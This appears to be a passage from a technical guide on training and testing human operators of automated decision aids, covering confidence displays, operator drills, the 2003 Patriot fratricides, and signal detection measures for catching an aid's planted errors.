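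A high confidence rating also makes people less likely to catch an error. In the vehicle experiment, students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". The fuller display did not significantly reduce this effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* warns that this is a problem when the rating is wrong because the aid missed information or never had access to it.

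The missed storm is such a case, because the Recommender's confidence rating won't drop for a hazard that was left out of its calculation. The designer can reduce this risk by making the rating depend partly on a separate check of the inputs. For example, the two-radar aid could lower its confidence rating when the radars disagree, and show "confidence unavailable" when one of them stops reporting. It should not keep displaying the last rating, because users could mistake it for a current one.

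Ratings can also go out of date slowly. A figure from a trial two years ago may no longer apply after a software update, a new sensor or a move to another region. A label such as "right in 360 of 400 missions, version 3, daytime only" is longer than "90%", but it lets an operator on a night mission see that the figure comes from different conditions. The details could appear on request, with a warning on the main screen whenever the current case doesn't match them.

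Someone also has to keep checking a sample of the high-confidence cases. If operators check only when confidence is low, the organisation will rarely discover errors in the other cases, and its records will make the high ratings look more accurate than they are. Suppose operators check a random tenth of the cases marked 90%. After 400 such cases, they will have checked 40 and should have found about four errors. If they find 16, the aid is right only about 60% of the time in these cases, and the 90% label should come off the screen until the designers have corrected it.

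## Training operators of older systems

Many aids are already in service without the displays and ratings described so far. Suppose a unit has an early version of the Recommender that shows only a vehicle's name. The operators have learned that it misses storms, but the supplier can't deliver a new display for three years. Until then, the unit can change what its operators know and do, but not what the aid shows them.

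Training can make up for some of what the screen lacks. Operators can learn that this aid fails when a storm lies on a vehicle's route, and that its faulty recommendations look the same on the screen as any others. They can learn to get the data elsewhere, for example by calling the weather desk. They can also practise choosing a vehicle without the aid, so that they know how to use the data.

None of this is much use alone, because an operator who knows that the Recommender misses storms still has to find out whether there is a storm today. The operator may also need to find out how much time the storm adds and compare it with the aerial vehicle's six-minute lead. The vehicle would still be ahead if the storm added 2 minutes, but not if it added 14.

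### Meeting failures in training

The simplest training is to warn operators that the aid can be wrong. Experiments suggest that people check its output more if they have also seen it make errors.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two approaches in 2008 with 24 participants, who diagnosed faults in the simulated life-support system. All were told that the aid could fail, and one group also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. In the test, this group checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly than the other group, although still not completely. According to Manzey and colleagues, five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show reliably whether the training prevented such errors.

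In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, from the same laboratory, then tested a different kind of failure. They trained 24 engineering students over two days and later excluded one. The students diagnosed faults by hand on the first day. On the second, they learned to use the aid and were told to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

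The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

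People who had experienced missed alarms in training handled the first missed alarm in the test much better than those who had not. The other group had nearly caught up by the second missed alarm, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In real work, operators who learn this way might lose a vehicle.

Students who had learned to watch for missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. Bahner and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiment, people who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole aid. That is sensible, but it means that a course has to include each kind of failure that operators are likely to face.

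Five of the 24 people in the first experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 of the 23 in the second. Training can't explain all of this difference, because the first experiment also included people who had met no failures in training. Both experiments were small. The second tested people on the same day they trained with the aid, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

For the early Recommender, the drills should therefore include a missed storm, weights left over from an earlier mission, and a screen that shows no recommendation. They also need plenty of correct recommendations, or operators may learn to reject everything. Suppose drills raise the share of errors that operators catch from 30% to 60%, but raise the share of correct advice that they overturn from 5% to 10%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, their accuracy falls from about 92% to 88.5%. An instructor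 who counts only the errors caught would not notice this drop in accuracy. The drills would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did much more harm than overturning a correct one.

### Teaching when to doubt the aid

Drills show operators that the aid fails. If its failures follow a pattern, instructors can also teach the pattern.

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested this in the aircraft-rerouting experiment with novices that the FAA's 2019 handbook describes. In each scenario, the 16 participants had four minutes to reroute five aircraft around a storm while also doing the monitoring and messaging tasks. They earned points for choosing routes with good weather, little congestion and short delays. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three, and participants could view details of the routes it didn't recommend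 after a three-second wait.

The quality of the tool's recommendations depended on the direction of the flights and which of two algorithms it was using. One algorithm did well with eastbound flights and the other with westbound flights. When the algorithm didn't match the direction, the tool never recommended the best route. All participants knew that the tool's reliability varied, and they could see the direction and the algorithm's name before each scenario began. Only half of them also saw three slides that explained the pattern and got a printed card to remind them of it.

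The group that knew the pattern scored significantly higher than the other group when participants had many other tasks (p = 0.010), but about the same when they had few. The two groups also did equally well in scenarios without recommendations, so the extra slides had not simply made one group better at rerouting.

The participants' ratings of the tool suggest why the slides helped. People who knew the pattern rated the tool 7.2 out of 10 when it was reliable and 4.0 when it was not. The others rated it 5.5 and 4.8, so they had barely noticed the difference. Knowing the pattern would have mattered less in the quiet scenarios, where everyone had time to compare the routes. In the busy ones, people who knew it could tell when it was safe to skip the comparison.

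Each group had only eight people, and the difference between the groups over all the scenarios with recommendations was not significant (p = 0.089). Woroch and colleagues also report no sign that the benefit was larger when the tool was unreliable. People who knew the pattern may have rejected more bad routes, or they may have accepted good ones faster and used the time elsewhere. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the slides from that of the card. This hardly matters for a unit with an old system, because a card costs almost nothing and can go beside the screen.

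The card used the algorithm's name, which was already on display but which people didn't understand before this training. An older system may contain similar clues, such as a software version, a mode indicator or the time of the last weather update, that operators ignore because nobody has explained them.

Teaching a pattern is also safer than teaching only an overall percentage. Zingale and Woroch describe a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann with an aid that was right on 80% of trials. Some participants accepted an average of 95% of its recommendations. Others accepted about 82%, apparently to match how often the aid was right, and did worse. Instructors who give a percentage should therefore show the class why accepting 80% of such an aid's advice at random would make them right only 68% of the time.

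How people learn the pattern may matter less than one would expect. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) gave eight new volunteers a version of the course that showed screenshots during the lesson instead of letting them try the software. The volunteers did worse on the first practice scenario than people who had taken the interactive course, but there was no evidence that they did worse in the test. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Both groups also worked through practice scenarios after the lesson, so the result doesn't show that operators can learn from screenshots alone.

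### Explaining the aid's criteria

Operators can also learn what an aid takes into account. The first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues gives some idea of what this knowledge might achieve and how hard its effects are to measure.

The 72 students did much the same ship-steering task as in the experiment on confidence ratings. They learned that the rules of navigation favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship. The aid sometimes recommended a left turn because it was better overall. In an earlier study with a similar task, participants often rejected such recommendations, perhaps because they thought the aid did not take the rules into account. Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid so that it gave the rules equal weight with safety and efficiency, and told participants this.

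Participants followed 72% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study. They followed 68% of the wrong ones, compared with 85%. Both changes are improvements, and the paper attributes the better compliance to the explanation.

But the comparison is between two studies with different participants, not between randomly assigned groups. Both the aid and the instructions changed between studies, so people may have been responding to different advice. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Participants followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, where the explanation should have helped most. The paper gives the earlier study's figure as 48% in one place and 63% in another. If 63% is right, there was no gain on left turns.

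The participants also remained poor at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 72% of the correct recommendations to turn and 68% of the wrong ones, close to the result of accepting 70% at random. The aid was right in 87.5% of these cases, while participants would have been right in only about 67% even if they had always chosen the better turn after rejecting a wrong recommendation. Explaining the aid's criteria can remove a bad reason for rejecting its advice, such as a belief that it ignores the rules, but it can't show operators when the aid has misjudged another ship's course.

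Explaining how the aid works takes little effort, and for an older system the explanation may already be in the design documents. It should cover the factors the aid leaves out as well as those it counts. Telling operators that the Recommender compares travel time, discoverability and fuel but does not add storm delays would help them more than listing only the three factors it compares.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

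Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its software classifies each object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and then either the system fires automatically or the crew decides whether to fire. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

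The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had completed their training, but it had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats they would face in Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The software's criteria were also broader than the situation in Iraq required, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

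The crew also had little information to check the classification against. The Tornado did not reply to their electronic request for identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units could have given them. The track they could see met the criteria for a missile, and they had been trained in how to respond to missiles.

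In a 2005 summary of its own review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow, but was poorly suited to a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Iraq fired few missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to put some aircraft at risk.

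In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on the Army's Patriot missile system, criticised training that relied on rote drills. Crews practised a fixed response to what the screen showed, so they could operate the equipment quickly but had little basis for judging whether the software was right. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person has to approve each shot.

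The Defense Science Board called for crews to have more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training. The Army later updated the software and introduced an advanced course for Patriot operators. Hawley remained critical, partly because the Army moved people to new jobs before they could build much expertise.

It is unclear whether better training alone would have saved either aircraft, because identification and communications failures also contributed. But the Tornado inquiry describes a gap in training that a drill could have filled. A crew that had practised with friendly aircraft misclassified as missiles would at least have known that this error was possible. The crew would still have needed other information to check the classification against, such as the track's speed and height or a report from another unit, and time within that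 one minute to compare them.

### A training plan

Zingale and Woroch give six main guidelines for training people to use decision aids. Courses should cover the aid's purpose, its logic and its reliability, let people practise with it, concentrate on the functions each group will use, and prepare them for failures. When the FAA's researchers reviewed computer-based courses for air traffic managers, however, they found that the courses typically left out how reliable a tool was. Many taught a sequence of button presses without explaining the reason for each step, which some of the managers called "buttonology".

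The plan below applies the guidelines to the early Recommender. Its timings and pass marks are only starting points, because the handbook gives no intervals for spacing or repeating sessions.

| When | What operators do | What they should then be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Choose vehicles by hand from the routes, scores, weights and weather reports | Choose correctly in at least 18 of 20 missions, within the time limit |
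| Day 2, morning | Learn what the Recommender is for, what it counts and what it leaves out | Predict its recommendation for a mission, and say when that recommendation will be wrong |
| Day 2, afternoon | Use the Recommender on missions that include each known kind of failure, without advance notice | Find the missing data, reject the bad recommendations and keep the good ones |
| One week later | Repeat with new missions, radio traffic and other tasks | Do the same under a normal workload |
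| One month later, then every three months | Take a short set of new missions, some with failures and some without the aid | Stay close to the results from the first week |
| After any change to the aid | Learn which failures have gone and which are new | Correct the reference card |

Operators first practise choosing a vehicle from the data without the aid, because an operator who can't do this won't recognise a bad recommendation. The instructor can also see on day 1 who is failing at this, a problem that drills with the aid won't solve.

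On day 2, operators learn the aid's normal behaviour along with its failures. The FAA chapter recommends teaching users what normal output looks like so that they can tell whether the system is working properly. Asking operators to predict the Recommender's choice is a good exercise because it requires them to understand what the Recommender takes into account. An operator who correctly predicts that it will choose the aerial vehicle, and explains that this is because it leaves out the 14-minute delay, has understood the failure.

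The drills should not follow a pattern that operators can guess, such as one failure at the end of every session. Zingale and Woroch recommend problems of varying difficulty that resemble real work, with feedback that explains why a choice was wrong. After a missed storm, the instructor could show the weather report, the sum and the point at which the operator could have made the call. Operators should also get feedback when the aid's recommendation was correct, so that they find out if they overruled it needlessly.

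Some drills should remove the aid altogether. The FAA chapter requires training users to switch from automated to conventional systems. Operators need to notice that the aid has stopped and to work without it. A frozen screen that still shows the last vehicle's name would be a good test of whether they notice.

The week between the second and third sessions makes it harder for operators to succeed by remembering the previous day's missions. After the third session, the unit can base the interval between sessions on results. If operators catch 80% of planted errors in the first week and 55% after three months, three months is too long, and the unit could try six weeks. If they still catch 78% after three months, it might try a longer gap.

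The same course won't suit everyone. Operators in a desert may need drills on dust instead of snow, and a supervisor who only reviews decisions needs different practice from the person who makes them. Zingale and Woroch also suggest a forum where users at different sites can compare how they use a tool and what problems they have had. For an old system, this may be the fastest way to discover a new kind of failure, since a problem that would take years to appear at one site may appear within a month at another.

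### Fading skills and rare failures

Even good training has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The FAA chapter is somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that early training about automation bias may make new users less likely to accept wrong advice, but is less likely to help experts or to stop people overlooking problems that the aid fails to report. The experiments with the life-support system fit a position between the two, since training changed how people checked and sharply reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

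Skill also fades when an aid does the work. The FAA chapter warns of this repeatedly and requires that users can recover from an emergency or take over by hand without relying on skills that the automation has eroded. It doesn't say how fast this happens. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) suggests that some skills fade more than others. It tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

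These are close to the skills an operator needs to check an aid. A refresher should test whether operators can work out which vehicle to send from the weather reports and weights, not only whether they can send one without the Recommender. Operators can get some of this practice at no extra cost by doing real work without the aid for short periods, on quiet days and on missions where a mistake would do little harm.

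Rare failures are also hard to train for. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 500 cases and an operator handles ten cases a day. The operator will see one error every 50 working days on average, but has about a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. Each correct recommendation gives the operator another reason to stop checking. Quarterly drills can remind operators that errors happen, but operators expect something to go wrong during a drill and not during normal work. Drills are also unlikely to prepare them for kinds of failure nobody has listed, since practice with one kind did not carry over to another in the life-support experiments.

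### Cheap additions to an old system

Training can't give operators data that the system doesn't show, such as the length of today's storm delay. The unit may be able to get that data to them without changing the aid's software.

A separate weather display is the most useful addition for this failure. A tablet or spare monitor showing the same map as later versions of the Recommender would let operators see each storm and its effect. The unit should put the display next to the aid's screen, since extra displays drew some nuclear operators' attention away from the plant. The unit should also find out where the display gets its data, because a display that uses the same weather service as the aid will repeat that service's errors.

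If a second display is too expensive, a phone call may do. The unit can arrange for the weather desk to call whenever a storm of more than 5 minutes appears on a planned route. This works better than asking operators to call before every mission, which they may stop doing after a few weeks of clear skies. But silence could mean either a clear route or a busy weather desk, so the arrangement also needs a fallback, such as a short scheduled message ("no storms at 10:00").

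Operators can then use a written cross-check to make a decision from the data. For the storm mission, the card might have four lines: the aerial vehicle's time, the storm delay, the total, and the ground vehicle's time. Operators write the numbers down because people sometimes open the right data without taking them in. A box marked "weather checked" would be quicker to fill in, but an operator could tick it without looking at the data.

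Operators should have to fill in the card only for missions where it is likely to help, such as those for which the weather desk has reported a storm. If they have to fill it in for every clear route, they may start copying the numbers without thinking. The unit should keep the completed cards, because they also show how often the Recommender was wrong and whether the operator noticed.

If operators can't get the missing data from an outside source in time, neither a drill nor a card will help them catch the error. Until the new display arrives, the unit has to either stop using the Recommender when storms are likely or accept its mistakes.

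## Testing whether operators catch the aid's errors

A new display or training course can look convincing and still leave operators accepting bad advice. To check whether it does, the team has to give operators recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many they reject. The team should decide beforehand what result would count as a failure, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

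### A test that the design can fail

For the Recommender, the team might require operators with the new display to reject at least 60% of wrong recommendations and no more than 5% of correct ones. Operators should also choose the right vehicle more often than they would by accepting every recommendation. The aid's reliability determines whether meeting the first two targets guarantees this, as the break-even calculation showed.

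The test needs four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Operator alone, with the data | Whether the aid adds anything |
| Aid alone | Whether the operator adds anything |
| Operator with the recommendation but no data | The result that data access has to improve on |
| Operator with the recommendation and the data | How well the design works |

The difference between the last two rows is the benefit of data access. The vehicle experiments could not measure this benefit because everyone had the map. The team needs several lists of missions so that no operator sees the same mission twice, and it should rotate the lists between the arrangements. Otherwise, a harder list could make one arrangement look worse, as may have happened in Short's snow experiments.

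The FAA chapter requires a test with representative users in a realistic environment before a system goes into service, to confirm that their performance does not suffer and their workload does not rise. For an air traffic aid, that means testing with working controllers, a normal load of radio calls, and the other tools they use. Research studies rarely use such realistic conditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice, and 20 of them tested novices.

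The team can plant errors from its list of failures, such as a missed storm, an old set of weights or a misplaced aircraft. The errors should vary in size, because large ones are easier to catch. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. But they rarely revised their own ratings, though they often recognised that the AI was wrong. A test should therefore score operators' final decisions as well as whether they express doubt.

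If the aid uses a language model, asking the model to make mistakes may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a work-sample test in which the model refused all five requests to state a falsehood and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. The test software now inserts the errors after the model replies. The error should also be consistent throughout the output. If the recommendation names one drug and the explanation names another, operators may catch the mismatch without checking the patient's record.

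### What trust and preference ratings leave out

Questionnaires take less work than planting errors, but operators can like a display that does not help them, as most participants in Short's study did with the raw data. Trust ratings have a similar problem. Two operators might both rate their trust in an aid at 8 out of 10, even though one rejects 30 of its 40 wrong recommendations and the other rejects only 5. The FAA chapter warns that more trust is not always better, because people may overlook the automation's errors. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an aid appropriately.

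Helping people judge their own performance more accurately may not help them catch an aid's errors. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial helped people judge how well they did on logic problems. Among those who had misjudged their performance at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. However, the tutorial had no detectable effect on their accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. The estimated effect was a drop of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a modest benefit is still possible.

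### Comparing two displays with d′ and c

Suppose the team tests displays A and B on 200 cases each. The aid is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40.

| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 144 of 160 (90%) | 155 of 160 (96.9%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.86 |
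| Response bias (c) | −0.38 | −0.93 |

Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept. Then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(30%) is −0.524. For display A, d′ is therefore 1.282 + 0.524, or 1.806, and c is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524), or −0.379.

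A d′ of zero means operators accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. Some papers, including the one by Peh and colleagues, count a caught error as the hit, which leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 160 hits out of 160 become 160.5 out of 161.

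Operators distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones about equally well with either display, but they accept more of both with B. Accuracy is higher with B because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. However, operators accept 20 wrong recommendations with B, compared with 12 with A.

The better display depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With A, operators reject 16 correct recommendations and accept 12 wrong ones, for a total harm of 16*D* + 12*M*, where *D* is the harm from rejecting a correct recommendation and *M* the harm from accepting a wrong one. With B, the total is 5*D* + 20*M*. If the two errors are equally harmful, B is better, by 25 units to 28. If accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as harmful, A is better, by 64 to 85. A is better whenever *M* is more than 1.375 times *D*.

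That figure applies only to an aid that is wrong in 20% of cases. Suppose the real aid is wrong in 2% and operators accept and reject at the same rates as in the test. Over 1,000 cases, A would lead to 98 needless rejections and 6 accepted errors, while B would lead to about 31 needless rejections and 10 accepted errors. A would be better only if an accepted error were at least 17 times as bad as a needless rejection.

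Operators may also be able to change how far they lean without a new display. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the best value of c for an aid with reliability *r* is

ln[(1 − *r*)*M* / (*rD*)] / d′.

With display A and an aid that is right 80% of the time, this gives −0.77 if the two errors are equally bad, −0.38 if an accepted error is twice as bad, and +0.51 if it is ten times as bad. Operators using display A therefore lean about the right amount if an accepted error is twice as bad. If it is ten times as bad, they need instructions or training to reject more.

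The team should not draw firm conclusions from one test of this size. If the cases are independent, the 20-point difference in rejected errors has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +41 points. With four times as many cases, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 30 points. Repeated decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so the team should spread the cases over many operators.

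Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, while others saw evidence to explore but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the designs. But people who saw a recommendation were more willing to answer that the theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. People who saw only evidence showed no significant shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

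In that experiment, c measured a leaning towards answering "present", not towards accepting the AI's answer. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but their c did not differ. This is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

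An aid that is wrong in 1% of cases can easily get through a short trial without an error. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* independent cases is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 cases and reaches 95% only at 299. For an error rate *e*, the number needed for a 95% chance is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*),

or roughly 3/*e*. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the team needs 2,995. The cases also have to be independent, so 299 missions in one week of clear weather would show little about storms.

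From a single error, the team learns only whether one operator caught it on one occasion. If the aid errs in 1% of cases, a trial would need about 4,000 cases to collect 40 wrong recommendations, as in the display example. An operator who handles ten a day would take 400 working days.

By the same formula, if operators catch all ten planted errors, the team can say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 26% of such errors. To show with the same confidence that operators miss fewer than 10%, the team would need to see them catch 29 in a row.

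### How planting errors changes vigilance

Planting more errors shortens the test, but people find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Professionals show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists had,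 if anything, more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought all the patients were real.

The participants were looking for disease, not for an aid's mistakes, so the size of the effect may differ for operators checking an aid. Still, a test in which one recommendation in five is wrong probably overstates the share of errors operators will catch when one in 100 is wrong.

Planted cases can also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra trials with a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Further experiments suggest that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets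 that resembled the planted ones. So a unit that plants missed storms in everyday work may get better at catching missed storms but not old weights.

Many countries already require airports to test screeners with planted cases. The system adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, tells screeners when they have found one, and tracks each screener's results. It is less clear whether planted cases improve professional work more than other precautions do. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

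A team can compare displays in a test with many errors, since the extra vigilance those errors cause affects both displays. It can then measure the catch rate in a longer test with few errors. Operators should know that planted errors may occur, but not how many or when. If the test takes place during real work, the software has to stop a planted error before it affects anyone. Evans and colleagues kept the planted cases out of the official records, and the Recommender's software could cancel a planted mission before dispatch.

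### The first failure

Operators who have just encountered an error watch for the next one. In the life-support experiment with missed alarms, most people who had received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm but caught the second, and averaging the two results would hide that difference. The first failure deserves a separate result because it is closest to the situation operators face when an aid errs after months of correct advice.

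Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied this first failure and separated wrong advice from missing advice. A test should do the same, because operators catch a wrong recommendation by checking something on the screen, but when advice is missing, nothing on the screen prompts them to check.

Each operator has only one first failure, so this measure needs many operators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 70% and a 50% catch rate, the team needs about 90 operators per display. If the team tests only 12 operators and 7 catch the error, the true rate could be from about 28% to 85%. A test that small cannot show that the design is safe, though it can still expose a serious weakness.

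Simulation can supplement a small trial. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, compared a computer model of visual attention with pooled data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events. Such a model may help predict whether an operator will look at a warning, but not whether they will understand it.

### Reliance and resilience

The number of accepted errors does not distinguish operators misled by the aid from those who would have made the same mistakes without it. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that make this distinction by comparing people's decisions before and after the advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the advice is right.

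Suppose operators with display A were right at first in 32 of the 40 cases with wrong advice, and kept their answer in 28 of those. Their relative self-reliance is 28 out of 32, or 87.5%. Of the 12 errors they accepted, four were cases where they gave up a correct answer after seeing the advice, and eight were cases where they had already made the same mistake. A less persuasive display might prevent the first four, but preventing the other eight would require better data or more skill.

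In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By these figures, they were right in about 52% of disagreements. They would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI, but they would then have accepted all of its errors.

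Berger and colleagues propose that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, should settle each disagreement. In their reanalysis, this raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, but 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person. That person also rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers in these disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. The method therefore suits tasks where missing an error is not much worse than rejecting good advice. Adding people may also do little for rare errors. People who see the same rare targets can develop the same bias, so their mistakes don't cancel out (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

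In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants made a decision before seeing the advice. Deciding first may itself affect how people use the advice. If operators will see the recommendation immediately in real work, the team can instead get the unaided decisions from a separate group working on the same cases.

Liu's measures of resilience show how people's performance changes when an aid gets worse. In one dataset, people chose chess moves with advice that was right 80% of the time for 20 trials and 20% of the time for the next ten. They made good final choices in 69.6% of the last ten trials before the drop, 20.8% of the first five after it, and 32.8% of the last five. Over the ten trials after the drop, their performance averaged about 38.5% of its earlier level. Their initial choices, made without advice, did not worsen comparably, so the bad advice probably caused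 the decline. A real aid would rarely deteriorate so much at once, and ten trials are too few to show how far people would eventually recover.

Liu also examined cases where an otherwise useful aid gave misleading advice. In a task about art, accuracy on those cases fell from 51.2% before the advice to 34.0% after it. Among dermatology professionals, it fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. In the art task, people who did better on the misleading cases tended to do worse when the aid was right. A team that reports only how well people resist bad advice could therefore favor a display that makes people ignore the aid.

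### What to record in service

Even a good test covers only the failures the team thought of and the version of the aid it tested. Once the aid is in use, the unit should keep records that can reveal new problems.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation and the operator's decision, with the saved inputs and software version | How often operators override the aid, and in which conditions |
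| Whether the recommendation was right, for all overrides and a random sample of accepted recommendations | Misuse and disuse |
| Which data the operator opened, when, and for how long | Whether operators missed an error because they never saw the data |
| The aid's reliability in each condition, month by month | Drift |

The number of overrides is hard to interpret alone, because a fall could mean that the aid has improved or that operators have stopped checking. The share of overrides that are correct can also mislead. In the display example, operators with A made 44 overrides, of which 28 (64%) were correct, while operators with B made 25, of which 20 (80%) were correct. B looks better on this measure because a record of overrides omits the 20 errors that its operators accepted. The unit can find such errors only by checking accepted recommendations as well.

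Reviewers should judge each recommendation from the saved inputs and any later information, without knowing what the operator chose. Some cases will remain uncertain, because nobody can observe how long the rejected vehicle would have taken.

Records of which data operators opened help to explain why they accepted the aid's errors. If they never opened the weather map, the unit can make it easier to access or prompt operators to check it. If they opened it and still accepted the error, they may have looked at the map without taking in what it showed, as some students did with the data in the life-support experiments.

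Operators may be slow to notice that an aid has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that sometimes became less reliable without warning. For people to have an even chance of having reported a decline after 100 cases, an aid that began at 90% reliability had to lose about 4.6 percentage points, and one that began at 75% had to lose 2.5 points.

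The lower figure partly reflects participants' greater readiness to report a problem with the 75% aid. In the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in that aid when there was none, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. Participants also checked every output and knew to watch for a decline, so operators with other work to do would probably be slower to notice one.

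A statistical check requires about 250 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the unit checks only 20 cases a month, this takes more than a year, so a safety-critical aid may need a larger monthly sample or automatic comparison with later outcomes.

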